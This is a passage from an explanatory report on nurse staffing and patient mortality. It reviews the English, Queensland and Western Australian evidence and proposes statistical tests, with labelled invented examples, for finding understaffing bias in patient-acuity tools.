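Deaths also have many causes besides a lack of nurses. *Registered nurse, healthcare support worker, medical staffing levels and mortality* compared 137 English hospital trusts. Once the analysis included doctors and support workers, deaths had a statistically significant link with doctor staffing but no longer with nurse staffing. However, in a smaller group of trusts where nurses had reported the staffing on their own wards, higher nurse staffing was linked to fewer deaths.

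Patient outcomes also vary with who supplies the hours. On the 32 English wards, each day with at least 1.5 hours per patient from temporary registered nurses was associated with a 12% higher hazard of death. Temporary nurses may know the ward less well, or hospitals may call them in when a ward is already in difficulty. In either case, two wards with the same total hours can have different outcomes.

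Even with a perfect curve, if every extra nurse prevents some harm, somebody has to choose how much harm is acceptable and how much to pay to avoid more. The definition of need as the care required for "an acceptable standard" already includes this choice. Outcomes can show that a figure is too low, because patients die who would have lived with more nurses, but they can show that a figure is right only if people have already agreed on that standard.

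### Nurses added by law

Managers send extra nurses to wards where they expect trouble, so in ordinary data the extra nurses can look useless or even harmful. Staffing changes caused by a law or a labour settlement have little to do with how ill a ward's patients are on a given day.

Queensland, Australia, introduced minimum nurse-to-patient ratios in selected public hospitals in 2016. The law required one nurse for every four patients on day shifts, according to India Med Today's *More nurses lead to fewer patient deaths, readmissions*. McHugh, Aiken and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality*, compared 27 hospitals under the law with 28 others that treated similar patients. The study covered 231,902 patients before the change and 257,253 two years after it.

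The odds of dying within 30 days fell by 11% in the hospitals under the law (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.84 to 0.95) and rose by 7% in the comparison hospitals, though that rise could be chance (1.07, 0.97 to 1.17). The ratio of the two is 0.83, so the odds fell by about 17% relative to the comparison hospitals. Readmissions within seven days stayed the same in the hospitals under the law and rose by 6% in the comparison hospitals. McHugh and colleagues estimate that fewer readmissions and shorter stays saved more than twice the cost of the extra nurses.

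They also linked outcomes to the size of the change in staffing. One fewer patient per nurse reduced the odds of death by 7% (0.93, 0.86 to 0.99). Going from five patients per nurse to four at all times gives a ward 1.2 more nursing hours per patient day. The effect is therefore close to the 8% per hour in the English data, although the two studies measured staffing so differently that the similarity may be partly chance.

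The Queensland study took its staffing figures from surveys of nurses, and these were reliable for only 36 of the 55 hospitals. The government did not choose the hospitals at random, and with data from only two points in time, nobody can check whether the two groups were already diverging before the law. Despite these weaknesses, the study is stronger evidence that extra nurses save lives than studies of ordinary staffing, because it has a comparison group and a known reason for the change in staffing.

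After a strike by nurses in 2001, an industrial tribunal ordered Western Australia's public hospitals to place each ward in one of seven categories, based on features such as patients' complexity and turnover, and to give it a fixed number of nursing hours per patient day. The state's wards gained 313 full-time posts. *The impact of the nursing hours per patient day (NHPPD) staffing method* (Twigg, Duffield and colleagues, 2010) covers 236,454 patients in the three Perth hospitals that received most of those posts. The death rate was 25% lower after the change than before (rate ratio 0.75, 0.66 to 0.87).

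A fall that large is hard to attribute to staffing alone. The study had no comparison hospitals and did not adjust for patients' characteristics, so any other improvement in care at the time would count as an effect of staffing. The rise in nursing hours in the three hospitals was not statistically significant. In the one hospital with ward-level data, deaths also fell by 28% on the wards allotted 5.75 hours, where nursing hours had dropped slightly.

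A later economic analysis, cited in the scoping review, estimated that the Western Australian change cost 8,907 Australian dollars per year of life gained, which is cheap by the usual standards of health care. But if the extra nurses caused only a third of the fall in deaths, the cost per year of life gained would be roughly three times as high.

### What extra nurses do to the record

Adding nurses can also reveal need that is missing from a short-staffed ward's records. Suppose two wards each have 7 nursing hours per patient day, but one needs 8 and the other needs 7. If nurses chart 98% of the care they give, both wards record 6.86 hours. If a law then raises staffing on both wards to 9 hours, the first ward's recorded hours rise to 7.84, while the second's stay at 6.86.

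If the law raised staffing to only 7.5 hours, the first ward would record 7.35 hours, and the hospital would know only that the ward's patients needed at least 7.5.

The hospital could draw the wrong conclusion if nurses with more time chart more fully, which would raise the second ward's record to 7 without any change in care, or if they do things that patients like but do not strictly need. Observers could measure the effect of fuller charting by timing care before and after the change. Whether the extra care was needed again depends on what counts as an acceptable standard.

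A hospital that knows a new staffing minimum is coming could save several months of patient scores beforehand and compare them with the scores afterwards. It should include some wards that already meet the minimum, in case scores are changing everywhere. The Australian studies looked at patients' outcomes and did not make this comparison.

### A test for understaffing bias

A hospital does not have to wait for a law to find out whether its tool reads too low on short-staffed shifts. It can have outside raters assess some of the same patients:

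1. Choose a mixture of well-staffed and short-staffed shifts on the same wards, using the roster and not the tool to decide which are which.
2. Draw patients at random from each shift.
3. Have a nurse from outside the ward examine each patient at about the time the tool scores them, without seeing the score, and estimate the hours of care the patient needs.
4. Subtract the rater's figure from the tool's to get the tool's error.
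5. Fit a straight line relating the error to the number of hours the shift was short.

The slope of the line is the understaffing bias. In this invented example, patients need the same care on both kinds of shift.

| Shift | Hours short | Raters' figure | Tool's figure | Tool's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully staffed | 0 | 7.5 | 7.4 | −0.1 |
| Short-staffed | 1 | 7.5 | 7.0 | −0.5 |

The tool's estimate is 0.1 hours too low even on fully staffed shifts, and it falls by another 0.4 hours for each missing nursing hour. On a 20-patient ward, a shortage of 20 nursing hours a day would lower the estimate by 8 hours, or about one nurse's shift.

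The slope also shows what would happen if the hospital staffed the ward at the tool's figure each round. A ward that started one hour short, at 6.5 hours, would get 7.0, then 7.2, then 7.28, and settle at about 7.33, still slightly short. With a slope of 1, the shortage would instead grow by 0.1 hours every round.

The number of patients required is manageable. If the tool and the rater typically differ by 1.5 hours on a single patient, about 220 patients on each kind of shift would give an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 0.4 hours. The hospital would need more patients if the tool's errors tend to be similar for patients on the same shift, so it should spread the sample over many shifts. If the 847 double ratings from the SNCT pilot still exist, adding each shift's staffing to that data might be enough for a first attempt.

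### What would invalidate the test

The raters must examine patients, not just read the charts. If nurses on a short shift did not record that a patient had become confused, a rater who relied on the chart would miss it too. If this lowered the raters' figure on short shifts from 7.5 to 7.3, the bias would appear to be 0.2 instead of 0.4.

Raters who can see that a ward is struggling may do the opposite and rate its patients as needier. If their figure on short-staffed shifts rose to 7.7, the bias would appear to be 0.6. It is hard to keep raters from noticing that a ward is short of nurses, but having them assess a few written cases between patients would show whether their standards shift with their surroundings.

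The hospital should measure each shift's shortage against the nursing hours per patient that the ward normally plans. As with California's staffing records, a shortage calculated from the tool's own requirement looks smaller than it is when the tool underestimates need.

Short-staffed shifts may differ from fully staffed ones in other ways. If most of them are at weekends, when the tool handles the mix of patients badly, the line will make a weekend problem look like a staffing problem. Shifts that are short-staffed because a nurse called in sick that morning make the best comparison. The hospital should also stop managers from using the raters as extra staff on the worst shifts, because it most needs to include those shifts.

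Even a well-run test detects only errors that change with staffing. If the outside raters come from the same profession and have the same low expectations, all their figures might be an hour too low. The tool's errors would then appear to be +0.9 and +0.5, and the slope would still be 0.4. The hospital would measure the understaffing bias correctly but conclude that the tool overestimates need.

Missed needs and exaggerated ones can cancel out in the slope, so the hospital should also record the errors for individual patients.

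### Combining imperfect measures

Because each measure has its own faults, a hospital might want to combine several. Averaging them reduces unrelated errors but not a bias they all share. If three measures each have a typical error of 0.6 hours, and those errors are unrelated, their average has a typical error of about 0.35 hours. If all three are also half an hour too low because everyone involved is used to short staffing, the average will be half an hour too low as well.

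Three measures can even show how accurate each one is, without anyone knowing the true need. The calculation uses *variance*, which describes how widely one set of figures spreads, and *covariance*, which describes how much two sets vary together. If the measures' errors are unrelated, need is the only thing that makes them rise and fall together. The part of a measure's variance that it does not share with the others must then be error:

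error variance of A = variance of A − (covariance of A and B × covariance of A and C) / covariance of B and C

This fails badly if two of the measures share an error. Suppose a hospital has a tool's scores, the ward nurses' judgements and an outside rater's estimates for many ward-days, and true need has a variance of 1. The tool and the ward nurses both underestimate need on short-staffed days, which gives them a shared error with a variance of 0.5. Each also has a separate error with a variance of 0.2. The outside rater's error has a variance of 0.3 and is unrelated to the others.

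| Measure | True error variance | Error variance from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Ward nurses' judgement | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Outside rater | 0.30 | 0.63 |

The formula ranks the best measure last because it counts the shared error as need. A hospital that gave more weight to the measures that agree would make its estimate worse. The formula also cannot detect a constant error, since subtracting an hour from every figure does not change the variances.

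A safer reference standard combines measures whose errors have different causes and a known direction. Timed care is normally a minimum estimate of need, provided nurses are not giving care that patients don't need. Adding an estimate of missed care brings it closer to need. If observers time 6.8 hours of care per patient and outside raters find another 0.6 hours of care left undone, the total is 7.4 hours. An AI estimate of 7.0 hours is then probably too low, and the hospital can check by adding half an hour of nursing per patient on some randomly chosen days and seeing whether the care given rises.
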